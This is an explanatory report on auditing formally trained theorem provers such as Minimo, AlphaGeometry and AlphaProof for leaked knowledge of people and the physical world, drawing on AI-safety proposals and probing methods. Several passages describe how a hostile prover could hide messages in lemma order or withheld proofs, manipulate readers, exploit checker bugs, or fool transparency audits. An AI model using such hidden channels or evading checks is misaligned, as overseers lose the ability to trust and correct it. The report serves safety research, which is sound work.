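# Testing formally trained provers for hidden knowledge of humans and the physical world

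## Why test a mathematics-only prover for knowledge of the world

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is software for stating theorems in a formal language and checking every step of their proofs. A prover is a machine-learned system that searches for proofs, which a separate proof assistant then checks. Several writers on AI safety have considered a very capable prover that learns only from formal mathematics. Such a system might do valuable intellectual work without any knowledge of people, computers or the physical world, and without knowledge of people, it would have difficulty manipulating them.

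The proposal depends on the prover actually being ignorant of the world. World knowledge here means facts about people, language, physics or hardware that could have been otherwise and do not follow from the axioms. A leak is any route by which such information gets into training data or a training environment that should exclude it. Developers could test a finished prover for the effects of leaks, but nobody appears to have published such a test of a formal prover. The available evidence comes from tests on other systems.

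### What a checked proof guarantees

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A statement is therefore provable only relative to a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a statement one system cannot derive is trivially derivable in another that takes it as an axiom. Two systems come up repeatedly in the safety literature. The Peano axioms describe the whole numbers using zero, an operation that takes each number to the next, and the principle of induction. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is much stronger and can express nearly all ordinary mathematics.

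A program can check a formal proof without insight, by confirming that the rule applies at each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, even if the author is a liar or a machine typing at random. The reader still has to trust the axioms, the checking program and the computer it runs on. The reader also has to trust that the formal statement means what the person who typed it intended, which no checker can confirm.

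The checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so the prover has a good deal of freedom in how it writes one. Suppose a proof uses twenty lemmas that do not depend on one another. The prover can list them in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, and the checker will accept every one. The choice of order can carry about 61 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number), enough for seven characters of ordinary computer text. The prover can encode more in the names of the lemmas, unnecessary detours and the time it takes to answer.

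To use this freedom on purpose, a prover would need some idea that a reader exists and of how the reader would react. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) discuss mathematical software as a more modest system related to the "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle can affect the world only through its user, so the main danger they report is manipulation of the user. They cite earlier writers who feared that an advanced oracle would guess each person's weaknesses, which requires knowledge of people. A prover without that knowledge could still vary its proofs, but it could not tailor them to a reader.

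A prover whose training rewards accepted proofs may stumble on an error in the checker and exploit it without knowing that the checker is a program. Ignorance of computers doesn't prevent this, but it should give some protection against a deliberate attack that extends from the checker to the machine and network around it, because planning such an attack requires that knowledge.

### The provability oracle

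Developers who worry about this freedom can limit what the system outputs or what it knows. Both ideas have been discussed for years. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, paulfchristiano (2010) imagined a brilliant and hostile genie that can reach the world only by speaking through a filter its owner controls. This restricts the genie's output and assumes nothing about what it knows. A proposal in the discussion thread *The Friendly AI Game* was instead to keep an AI inside a simulated universe. A critic replied that such an AI could be a very good theorem prover, but that without information about the world it could not say how to make money or translate a book into Finnish.

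*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an undated dialogue by Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects to each version. She puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob suggests that it might manipulate the radio waves through the currents in its transistors. She adds three layers of simulation and withholds all information about the hardware. Bob says that it can manipulate the human who reads the answers. Alice says that nobody will tell it about humans, and Bob answers that it may "deduce an awful lot by looking at its own code".

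Alice then stops trying to keep the system ignorant and restricts its output instead. Bob objects that even a few bits are too many if they answer a question such as which of two policies is better, since the answer could steer events towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last design, the system produces ZF proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs a 0 or a 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

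This safety does not depend on the prover's ignorance. For a theorem that people chose in advance, a working verifier outputs a 1 only if a proof exists, so a hostile prover can only withhold a proof that it could have given. Over many theorems, the pattern of withheld proofs could still carry a message, though this channel is about as narrow as a useful one can be. A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* page noted that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. Another comment there compared the whole device to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

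Bob's remaining complaint is that the device is useless for making the world safe. Alice replies that it could settle whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable in ZF, and might advance mathematics beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob answers that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Alice then proposes that the system suggest theorems too. This worries Bob again, because an outline of an AI design with a proof attached gives the system plenty of room to hide something.

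This exchange shows why it matters what the prover knows. Almost anyone who wants more than a 0 or a 1 from a prover, whether to read its proofs or to let it propose lemmas, has to widen the channel whose narrowness made the last design safe. Safety then depends partly on the prover's ignorance. Yet the dialogue dismisses this safeguard in one line about the system's own code, and Alice never asks how much a system could deduce from that code.

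### Human models, for and against

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a fuller case for keeping information about people out of the training data. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns about human preferences, approval, behaviour or thinking, and they ask researchers to put more effort into designs that do without them.

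Kumar and Garrabrant's leading argument is that human models make audits by humans less independent. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a city, and experts find the design convincing. If the system learned what convinces experts, their approval is weak evidence that the design is good, since a design that merely looks good may be easier to find than one that is good. If the system learned only about transit, their approval is better evidence. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, human models raise the mutual information (the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. They compare this to a student studying past tests instead of the material.

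The argument applies only partly to a prover. A program checks whether the proof is valid, and charm has no effect on that program. But people still judge by eye whether a definition captures the intended notion and whether a suggested theorem deserves attention, and Bob did not want to entrust these judgements to a hostile system.

The second argument is that developers may introduce bugs when implementing a sound design, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect these to be worse when the system's behaviour depends on knowledge of people. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". They also suggest that a detailed model of a person might be capable of suffering, and that predicting human choices might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think such parts would increase the risk only slightly.

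They acknowledge several difficulties. It is unclear how to turn a solved technical problem, such as theorem proving, one of their own examples, into a good future without putting human values in somewhere. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to get good performance. The most important difficulty for an audit is that even abstract tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". For example, a collection of puzzles contains information about its designers.

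Garrabrant's main concern later became the ability to see what a system is doing, as he told Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a conversation transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He guessed that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of telling a system that models humans to manipulate them from one that models them for a legitimate purpose. If he is right, a rule against all modelling of people is easier to enforce than a rule against harmful modelling, because an auditor who finds anything about people has found a violation. This seems the best reason to think a mathematics-only prover is a good candidate for testing.

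Shah agreed that a system confined to science would be lower-risk when somewhat smarter than humans, since it would need a model of people to betray them successfully. He was far more worried about the same approach with much more capable systems. A system with goals may seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, and it might then learn about people very quickly. He also thought that useful scientific reasoning would be much harder to learn from scratch than from humans. He rated a rival plan, in which AI systems learn from human experts who themselves work with AI helpers, as more than a hundred times more likely to succeed. Garrabrant did not claim that his own approach was likely to work, but he wanted more people to study it because its risks were of a different kind.

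### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the idea into a proposal called STEM AI, a system that would learn purely from abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. During training, developers would use transparency tools, meaning methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network, to ensure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". A prover trained on formal mathematics is a narrow case of STEM AI. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits, chiefly that a system without models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its operators.

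The proposal thus already calls for an audit, though it doesn't describe a particular tool or set a standard for passing. In discussing another of the eleven proposals, Hubinger writes that transparency checks give developers a "mulligan", a term he takes from the neural network interpretability researcher Chris Olah for a chance to throw the model away and start over if they find something wrong. But Hubinger doubts that such checks would catch a deceptive model that was actively trying to defeat them.

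A prover that does not know auditors exist has no reason to hide what it knows from them. The tools should therefore be most reliable on a prover that knows nothing about the world and least reliable on one that has learned a great deal about its operators. An auditor cannot justify trusting the tools by assuming the prover is ignorant, because the tools are meant to test that assumption.

Hubinger also does not think a successful audit would be enough. A model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models that reason about things outside it. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from running any search for ways to meet objectives of its own, or ensuring that any such search scores outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. The lack of human modelling might make either condition easier to enforce. However, because the safety argument relies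 on the system not modelling humans, nobody could use the system to help align other AI systems with humans. Its technical results might also make more dangerous AI easier to build.

### What the axioms leave open

People disagree about whether a prover could stay ignorant of humans and the physical world. Those who think it could argue that nobody can derive the existence of the physical world from the Peano axioms, so a system that has seen only consequences of those axioms has no way to find out about it. If developers want to include computer code, they can strip out variable names and other details that hint at people. This produces sanitized data, which is formal training data without names, comments or other traces of people and the world.

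Their opponents answer that a strong reasoner needs very little evidence. It may look at its own code, as Bob said, or notice how its hardware behaves. They add that it could do harm without knowing much about people, because breaking out of a badly secured computer takes knowledge of that computer, and engineers struggle to secure computers even against humans.

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is the classic statement of how much can be inferred from a few clues. In the story, an Earth with an average IQ of 140 sees stars brighten and dim at one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows by 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. A second grid arrives ten years later, followed by others. From a few of these grids, people work out that the senders live in a space of three plus two dimensions and begin to infer its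 physics. Much later they also infer the senders' psychology, conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer, and escape through persuasion and hacking. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disagreed in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that the frames are not enough to distinguish between the candidate theories. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of roughly 2 × 10^-12 newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly ten billion times as much. In the frames, objects accelerate downwards at the same rate. An accelerating spaceship or a floor that pulls on things would explain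 that, and isolating the real cause took purpose-built equipment. To illustrate the problem, titotal shows pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics whose code contains no law of gravity.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to if we separate necessary facts from contingent ones. A theorem of arithmetic holds whatever the laws of physics are. If W is the way the world happens to be and T is the set of all theorems that follow from the Peano axioms, then T is the same for every value of W. Learning T therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the different worlds, however intelligent the learner is: P(W | T) = P(W). *That Alien Message* contains the same principle, that a bit cannot convey information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation.

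Because the set of all theorems is infinite, a prover trains on a selection S, which depends on the world W. People with other interests, other bodies or another physics would have written down other theorems, so P(S | W) varies with W, and S is evidence about W even though every statement in it is a necessary truth. Symbols can also carry information about the world, as base-ten numerals give a small clue about the creatures who use them. Time limits, memory limits and calculation errors provide evidence about the hardware. Feedback also carries information when people adjust the rewards or the order of problems in response to what they see.

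Sanitized data close off most of the second route and leave the others open. A system that invents its own training problems would close off more of the first, although somebody still has to write the program that decides what counts as a problem. The system's own code could have been written differently and is full of clues, but a prover trained only on formal statements does not see that code unless somebody shows it. Limits on running time are harder to hide from the prover.

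The argument from contingent facts does not show that a small leak is harmless. As Yudkowsky argues, each additional bit can be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and people tend to underestimate how far that goes. A reasoner might also start with a preference for simple worlds and, if the actual world is simple, guess well from little evidence. But titotal adds that the number of bits is a poor guide to what a leak reveals. A system may learn nothing about gravity from a million files of algebra, yet learn that programmers exist from one forgotten comment in a source file. An audit therefore has to check for each kind of leak separately, since a clean result for one kind is little evidence about the others.

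### When the audit becomes a leak

Garrabrant and Shah agreed that auditors can themselves give a system information about humans if they provide feedback on how it thinks. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, but there is no neat human-free standard for how to think, so a system given feedback on its process will pick up information about the people who supply it. Shah guessed, using a number he admitted making up, that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten. He thought it would hardly matter for a sales or marketing system, which learns about people anyway. A prover is more like the physics system. Its ordinary training signal comes from a proof checker and is unusually free of human judgement, which an overseer would introduce by rewarding or punishing its way of thinking.

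Developers can partly answer this objection by freezing the trained model and running every test on a copy. They can read the copy's activations, give it problems full of clues about the outside world, and then delete it. The original keeps no record of the tests, so the prover cannot learn about its auditors from the audit as long as the results never return to training.

Audit results can still influence the final model, though, if developers act on them. A team that finds a leak will probably discard the run, train again, perhaps with cleaner data, and keep the first model that passes. Repeated auditing and debugging favours systems that pass the audit, whether the knowledge is absent or the audit missed it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it weaker than optimisation inside training, which seems correct. Choosing one model out of a thousand conveys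 at most about ten bits of information from the audit into the final model. Selection also cannot teach a model anything, since it only picks among models that training has produced on its own.

Retraining until a model passes an audit can defeat the audit. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes developers whose training ideas are bad nine times out of ten and who have a fairly good test for misalignment. The same arithmetic applies to leaks. Suppose that ten of a hundred training runs are clean, and that an audit gives the right verdict on 90 per cent of clean runs and 90 per cent of leaky ones. Nine clean runs and nine leaky ones pass, so a passing model has a one-half chance of being clean, which is much better than one in ten but far from assurance. If instead an unnoticed flaw in the data pipeline makes every run leak, and the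 audit's errors are independent from run to run, a team that retrains until a model passes will need ten attempts on average, and the model it keeps will be leaky.

When developers repair the data, they will remove the leaks their tests detect and keep the ones their tests miss, so a test that has guided the repairs loses some of its value as evidence. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on detectors, argues more generally that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure, and that some measures are better held in reserve. For a prover, this suggests holding back a few tests, running them once on the final model, and deciding beforehand what to do if it fails. If the team would simply start again after a failure, the reserved tests would be guiding the repairs too.

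### Facts, structure and traces of selection

An audit may find that the prover has information about the world, such as that its problems come from people or that a physical machine cuts off its search after a certain time. The audit is meant to detect facts like these. They could have been otherwise, and a system that has them could in principle use them to predict something outside mathematics.

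Much of what looks like world knowledge inside a prover will be general structure that is useful in many domains. Bernhard Riemann developed his curved geometries before Einstein used them to describe gravity, so a network can represent curved space without representing gravity. Proof checking is an even closer example, because Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic can encode formulas and proofs as numbers, which makes proof checkers a topic within arithmetic. A prover might therefore learn a great deal about checkers as mathematical objects without learning that one of them is checking its work. Such structure would appear in a prover trained in any possible world, so finding it does not show that information about our world leaked into the prover.

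General reasoning about agents may matter for safety even in a prover that knows nothing about the world. One participant in the Garrabrant-Shah discussion asked about a system that reasons about agents in general and might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant thought such general reasoning was "already scary, but not as scary". Theorems about strategies in games are necessary truths, so cleaning cannot remove them from mathematics. A prover could therefore pass an audit for world knowledge and still pose this danger.

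Traces of human taste fall between the two. Mathematicians prefer some theorems to others, and a prover trained on their choices will come to expect short statements, certain favourite objects and the habits of particular fields. These expectations carry statistical information about people, but the network may not represent them as information about people. Garrabrant said in the same discussion that he did not mean mutual information to be the measure of whether a system models humans, and another participant suggested discounting whatever physics and other background facts already explain. The right correction for a prover is an open question. One sensible approach is to ask what the prover would learn differently from another selection of theorems based on the same axioms. Traces of taste should change with the selection, while general structure should remain. Neither is a belief about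 mathematicians, though a sufficiently capable system could perhaps infer things about them from their taste.

Three kinds of test help draw these distinctions. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, test whether the network contains information about the world. Behavioural tests examine whether such information affects what the model does, using only its outputs, output probabilities or solving times on tasks that contain no natural language. Comparing clean runs with leaky runs shows how often either kind of test would detect a given leak. Clean runs are trained on data that developers believe to be free of that leak, and leaky runs are identical except that developers have deliberately added it.

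## Three ways to train a prover, and what each could have learned about people

Testing whether a prover is ignorant of humans and the physical world makes sense only if its training could have left it ignorant of them. The published provers Minimo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof differ greatly in how much human writing went into them. Minimo started from a page of axioms, AlphaGeometry from theorems that a program generated at random, and AlphaProof from a large body of code and mathematical text.

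### Starting from the axioms

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built Minimo to learn mathematics without human examples. Its network is a small Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with about 8.45 million parameters that start at random values. The same network invents conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. The researchers supply only the axioms.

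Training runs in rounds. The network starts each round by writing 200 conjectures. A random network would almost never write a well-formed statement, so a separate program works out the allowed continuations at each point, and the network chooses among them. The system then tries to prove each conjecture with a tree search, which explores up to 1,000 positions while the network estimates which steps are promising.

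Minimo proves only about 10 to 20 per cent of its first conjectures, which leaves little to learn from, so it also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 fails because the statement is false, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. The system then stores that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. In the experiments without this step, the network drifted towards conjectures that were easy to prove.

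At the end of the round, the network trains on the proofs. It also learns to write conjectures of a given difficulty. A statement is difficult if the current network assigns its proof a low probability. The hardest tenth get the label "hard" and the easiest half the label "trivial". The goal in the next round is to generate hard conjectures that the network can still prove, so the problems become harder as the prover improves.

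Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds in each of three domains: propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic and group theory. They then tested the logic prover on 35 theorems from a textbook by Stephen Kleene, and the arithmetic prover on 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic in Lean. People had written all of these theorems, and none were used in training. The success rate on both sets rose as training went on. Only the final arithmetic prover could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

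These are modest results, as Poesia and colleagues acknowledge. Minimo cannot save theorems to reuse, so every proof starts from the axioms. The longest proofs it found for its own conjectures had between 7 and 11 steps, depending on the domain. It also tended to make conjectures harder by making them longer, which is not how mathematicians usually find deep theorems.

The axiom files use English-like names. The type of whole numbers is called `nat`, the logical connectives are `not`, `and` and `or`, and the associative law for groups is `op_assoc`. Another name, `exfalso`, comes from Latin. Minimo processes text one character at a time, so its input includes the spelling of these names. The strings used to query the network also contain the English words STATE, POLICY and VALUE. The axiom files include English comments as well, but these should not reach the network, because its input consists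 of proof states and possible steps.

A name like `nat` means nothing to a system that has never seen it used for anything else, but the pattern across names is more informative. The rules for "and" are `and_i`, `and_el` and `and_er`, and the rules for "if and only if" are `iff_i`, `iff_el` and `iff_er`, so a careful reasoner could notice that somebody named them according to a scheme. The logic file declares nineteen names totaling 87 characters, or at most 609 bits at seven bits per character. That is too little to learn English from, but it is still some information, and developers can easily replace the names with meaningless strings.

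Even the axioms reflect human choices. The group theory file includes the commutative law, under which the order of two elements doesn't matter. Because the definition of a group doesn't require this law, including it meant that Minimo learned only about commutative groups. Most of the rules also carry a mark that sets whether the search uses them forwards from known facts or backwards from the goal. These marks are human advice about how to find proofs.

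Nobody chose Minimo's training problems directly, though people wrote the program that rewards hard conjectures. Each search is limited to a set number of positions rather than a set time, so hardware speed should have little effect on the data.

### Random diagrams

AlphaGeometry has a narrower subject and far better results. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines a language model with a deduction engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of plane geometry until nothing new follows. Some proofs need an extra point that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine can't add one. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add, and the engine runs again.

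To train the language model, Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises and ran the engine on each. For every fact the engine derived, they traced which premises the proof had used. Sometimes the proof relied on a point that was not needed to state the conclusion. The model has to learn to suggest such extra constructions. After removing duplicates, they had more than 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 per cent of which used extra constructions.

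The language model started from random parameters and trained only on these synthetic theorems. The full system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students. The engine alone solved 14, and adding human-designed rules of thumb raised that to 18. A network can therefore learn a valuable mathematical skill without reading anything people wrote about mathematics.

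Most of the human contribution is in the building blocks. The deduction rules come from earlier human work, and the random generator picks from a list of constructions that includes the centroid and the excentre of a triangle, points that geometers found interesting enough to name. Trinh and colleagues credit this list for their generator's rediscovery of some known theorems. Random sampling removes other signs of human taste. For example, most of the synthetic premises lack the symmetry that people like in a geometry problem.

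The choice of plane geometry probably reflects the nearly Euclidean space in which people live. AlphaGeometry's formal language also contains a small piece of human history, because it gives angles as numbers from 0 up to 180, and no theorem requires a half-turn to have 180 parts.

The names matter less here than in Minimo because of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a custom tokenizer in which each whole word is one token. The network receives only a number for `coll`, short for "collinear", not its spelling. A few traces of convention remain, such as base-ten counting in the 1,000 tokens for referring to earlier statements, which run from (000) to (999).

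### Starting from human text

AlphaProof is the strongest of the three as a general prover, and its developers did not try to keep information about the world out of its training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained a 3-billion-parameter network to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, a large library of human-written mathematics in Lean. Each example pairs the state of a proof with the step its human author took next.

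The main phase was reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts problems and learns from its successes. Because people have written relatively few problems in Lean, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million natural-language problems into Lean. One problem can have many translations, so this produced about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked its attempts. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest.

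Removing the first stage would still leave information about people in AlphaProof's training data. The Mathlib examples contain human names and human habits of proof, and Hubert and colleagues kept them as 10 per cent of the training data during reinforcement learning. The choice of problems reflects what teachers and contest organisers like to ask. The translations add the habits of Gemini, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Gemini's mistakes can also reach the prover, because a wrong translation is still a usable problem if Lean accepts it as a statement. A translating model might also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the statements, which is one reason to study deliberately leaky runs.

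AlphaProof's published proofs show how hard it is to interpret such traces in a prover's output. Several use `and` as a variable name, and one uses `from'`. These names could come from the plentiful English AlphaProof was exposed to, but `and` is also a name in Lean. The reward depends on the number of steps in a proof, so nothing discourages strange variable names. An auditor who found the same words in the output of a supposedly clean prover would first have to check whether its formal training data could explain them.

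### Choosing a subject for the audit

AlphaProof doesn't meet the premise, because it was trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which clearly contain information about people. It could still help check the tests, since a probe that finds no knowledge of people in AlphaProof is probably too weak to trust on another prover.

Minimo is the most practical prover to test. One run took between 8 and 16 hours on a single graphics processor, so a hundred runs would take 800 to 1,600 processor-hours. An auditor could train many copies that differ only in their seed, their symbol names or a leak added on purpose. But Minimo may have learned nothing about the world simply because it is too small to infer anything. In that case, an auditor who found nothing in Minimo would learn little about a much more capable prover trained on the same kind of data.

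AlphaGeometry's language model would be a more demanding test, because it came from a large training run and learned something that helps solve olympiad problems. Its training data are also unusually easy to inspect, since a program generated all of them. However, the deduction engine does much of the proving, and the language model has the narrow task of suggesting geometric constructions. Neither system is nearly as powerful or general as the prover in the safety proposals.

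### What pretraining on human text adds

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text before it specialises. If pretraining on human writing makes provers much better, developers will be reluctant to build a powerful prover without it.

Chervonyi and colleagues made the most encouraging comparison while building AlphaGeometry2. They trained two models with 3.3 billion parameters on their synthetic geometry data, one from scratch and the other a Gemini model already trained on mathematical datasets. The pretrained model made better predictions at first, but the two were level after 200 billion tokens. They also performed about equally well on 50 problems from the IMO contests of 2000 to 2024.

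Two further comparisons had the same result. Custom tokenizers with a few thousand tokens did as well as a general one with 300,000, and translating the training data from the formal geometry language into English did not change the number of IMO problems solved. Developers of a sanitized prover could therefore use a small custom tokenizer and a purely formal language without an obvious loss in performance, at least in geometry. The choice of tokenizer matters because a general one carries traces of human text even if the network is trained from scratch. It tends to give common strings their own tokens and split rare ones, so how it divides a formula reflects what people often write.

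With only 50 problems, a difference of two or three could easily be chance, and the deduction engine solves 16 of them without any language model. The pretrained model had also specialised in mathematics, so the comparison provides little evidence about general web text. The pretrained model suggested somewhat different constructions from the others, and the combined system solved more problems when it used both kinds of model. An auditor therefore could not conclude from equal scores that the model had retained nothing from pretraining.

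An older comparison points the other way. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) built GPT-f, an early language-model prover for the formal system Metamath. They trained some models from scratch on Metamath proofs and pretrained others on CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages. They then trained some of the pretrained models further, either on code from GitHub or on WebMath, a collection of code, mathematical papers and posts from a mathematics forum. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each model proved.

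| Training before Metamath | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| CommonCrawl | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| Further training on GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| Further training on WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

Pretraining raised the larger model's score by 11 percentage points, 8 of which came from ordinary web pages. Polu and Sutskever suspected that pretraining had taught the models features that are useful in formal reasoning. Some of these might be shallow features of syntax, but they took WebMath's advantage over GitHub as a sign that others were more elaborate. This evidence is weak because the advantage is only about one percentage point, and with 1,000 theorems each score has a sampling error of about one and a half points. Using the same theorems for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

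The amount of formal data may explain why the two projects got different answers. GPT-f had about a billion tokens of formal training data, so a model trained from scratch went over the same proofs about 18 times. AlphaGeometry2 had around 300 million synthetic theorems. Pretraining may have helped GPT-f mainly by making up for scarce formal data. If so, a prover that generates enough problems of its own could do without pretraining. The two projects also differ in subject, model size and method, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

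Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solves 21 problems "without pretraining", compared with 25 for the full version. The omitted pretraining was a first pass over the synthetic proofs, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of training on human text.

### Why a gain doesn't show that world knowledge helped

Pretraining on CommonCrawl changes several things at once, so the 8-point gain doesn't show how much knowledge of the world helped. That knowledge is a plausible cause, since most web pages are about people, products and events, and very few are about set theory.

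Web pages contain some mathematics, including textbook explanations and worked exercises. Predicting web text on any subject also teaches a network to copy a long string exactly, keep track of which brackets are open, and recognise a pattern and fill it in with new content. A step in a Metamath proof consists almost entirely of such operations, since it takes an earlier theorem and substitutes new expressions for its variables. The pretrained models had also seen 260 billion more tokens than the models trained from scratch, which gave them far more practice of every kind.

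Because the comparison measures only the total effect, an 8-point gain might come entirely from copying and pattern matching, or it might equally come partly from the model's knowledge of people.

A different experiment could separate them. Developers would pretrain two provers on texts with the same mathematics, grammar and length. The facts about the world would be true in one text and consistently false in the other, with invented people, places and physical constants. If both provers did equally well after the same formal training, the true facts would have made no measurable difference to proving. Ideas that both texts share, such as that people exist and want things, could still have helped both provers.

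A prover can know a great deal about people that never helps it prove a theorem, so an auditor should also not assume that knowledge is absent because it doesn't improve the proofs. This unused knowledge would still matter if the prover ever had an opportunity to manipulate someone. Polu and Sutskever suggested studying what pretraining contributes by testing how well probes can tell true formal statements from false ones using different models' activations. That would show whether pretraining improved a model's mathematical features. An audit would need to use probes to test for facts about the world instead.

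### Self-play provers in 2026

Minimo uses self-play, in which one part of the system sets problems and another part solves them. Self-play systems are the most natural place to look for a strong prover trained without human data, since AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go and chess through self-play alone. In theorem proving, however, the stronger self-play systems still start from pretrained language models. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) contrasts Minimo, which learns from scratch, with the more recent STP, which starts from language models.

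*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human influence a modern self-play prover can contain. The system has a Solver that proves theorems, a Conjecturer that writes easier practice problems related to the unsolved ones, and a Guide that rates those problems. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained extensively on Lean. After 200 rounds, the Solver had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

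Human text enters this system at almost every stage. The target theorems are machine translations of problems that people wrote for students from primary school to university. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini filtered out theorems that seemed impossible to prove because of translation errors. Bailey and colleagues also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its ratings in the right format only about 55 per cent of the time. A prover that can follow written instructions even 55 per cent of the time has clearly learned from more than formal mathematics.

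Self-play tends to go wrong over long runs, and the Guide is there to prevent this. A Conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write complicated but useless problems. Without the Guide, more than 80 per cent of its problems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", and they also grew longer. The Guide prevented this by favouring problems that were relevant and clearly stated. The researchers wrote its instructions by reading generated problems, noting what was wrong with them, and telling the Guide to mark such problems down, which made their own taste in mathematics part of the reward.

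Minimo's conjectures also became longer without becoming deeper, though on a much smaller scale. Scaling it up will require a way to keep the problems interesting. The easiest is to use a language model that has learned from people, which would bring human judgement back into the training.

Chen and Li propose a measure that might remove the need for a human or a language model as judge. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if they would be about equally hard for every prover of a given type. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a conjecturer moves randomly along the links, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They also describe how a conjecturer could spread its problems across the network instead of producing variations on one idea.

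Whether this keeps human influence out depends on which provers define the links. Chen and Li give pretrained language models as an example, and if two theorems are equally hard for those models because people have written about both, the network of theorems already reflects human interests. Developers of a mathematics-only prover would have to define the links using provers trained from scratch, then test whether the method still works.

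## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In that respect it resembles the prover in the safety proposals. Researchers who studied its internals in detail found many human chess concepts there. Finding a human concept inside a prover would therefore not be enough to show that information about people had leaked into its training.

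### How a linear probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Suppose one layer of a prover has 512 activations. Every proof state that goes in then produces a list z₁, z₂, …, z₅₁₂. An auditor may want to know whether this layer carries some property, such as whether the current goal is true. The auditor collects many proof states, records the activations for each, and attaches a label c, which is 1 for a true goal and 0 for a false one. The next step is to fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations:

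g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b, without changing the network, so that g(z) is as close as possible to c on average over the examples. For yes-or-no labels, the auditor can pass the result through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. The probe is linear because it only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up.

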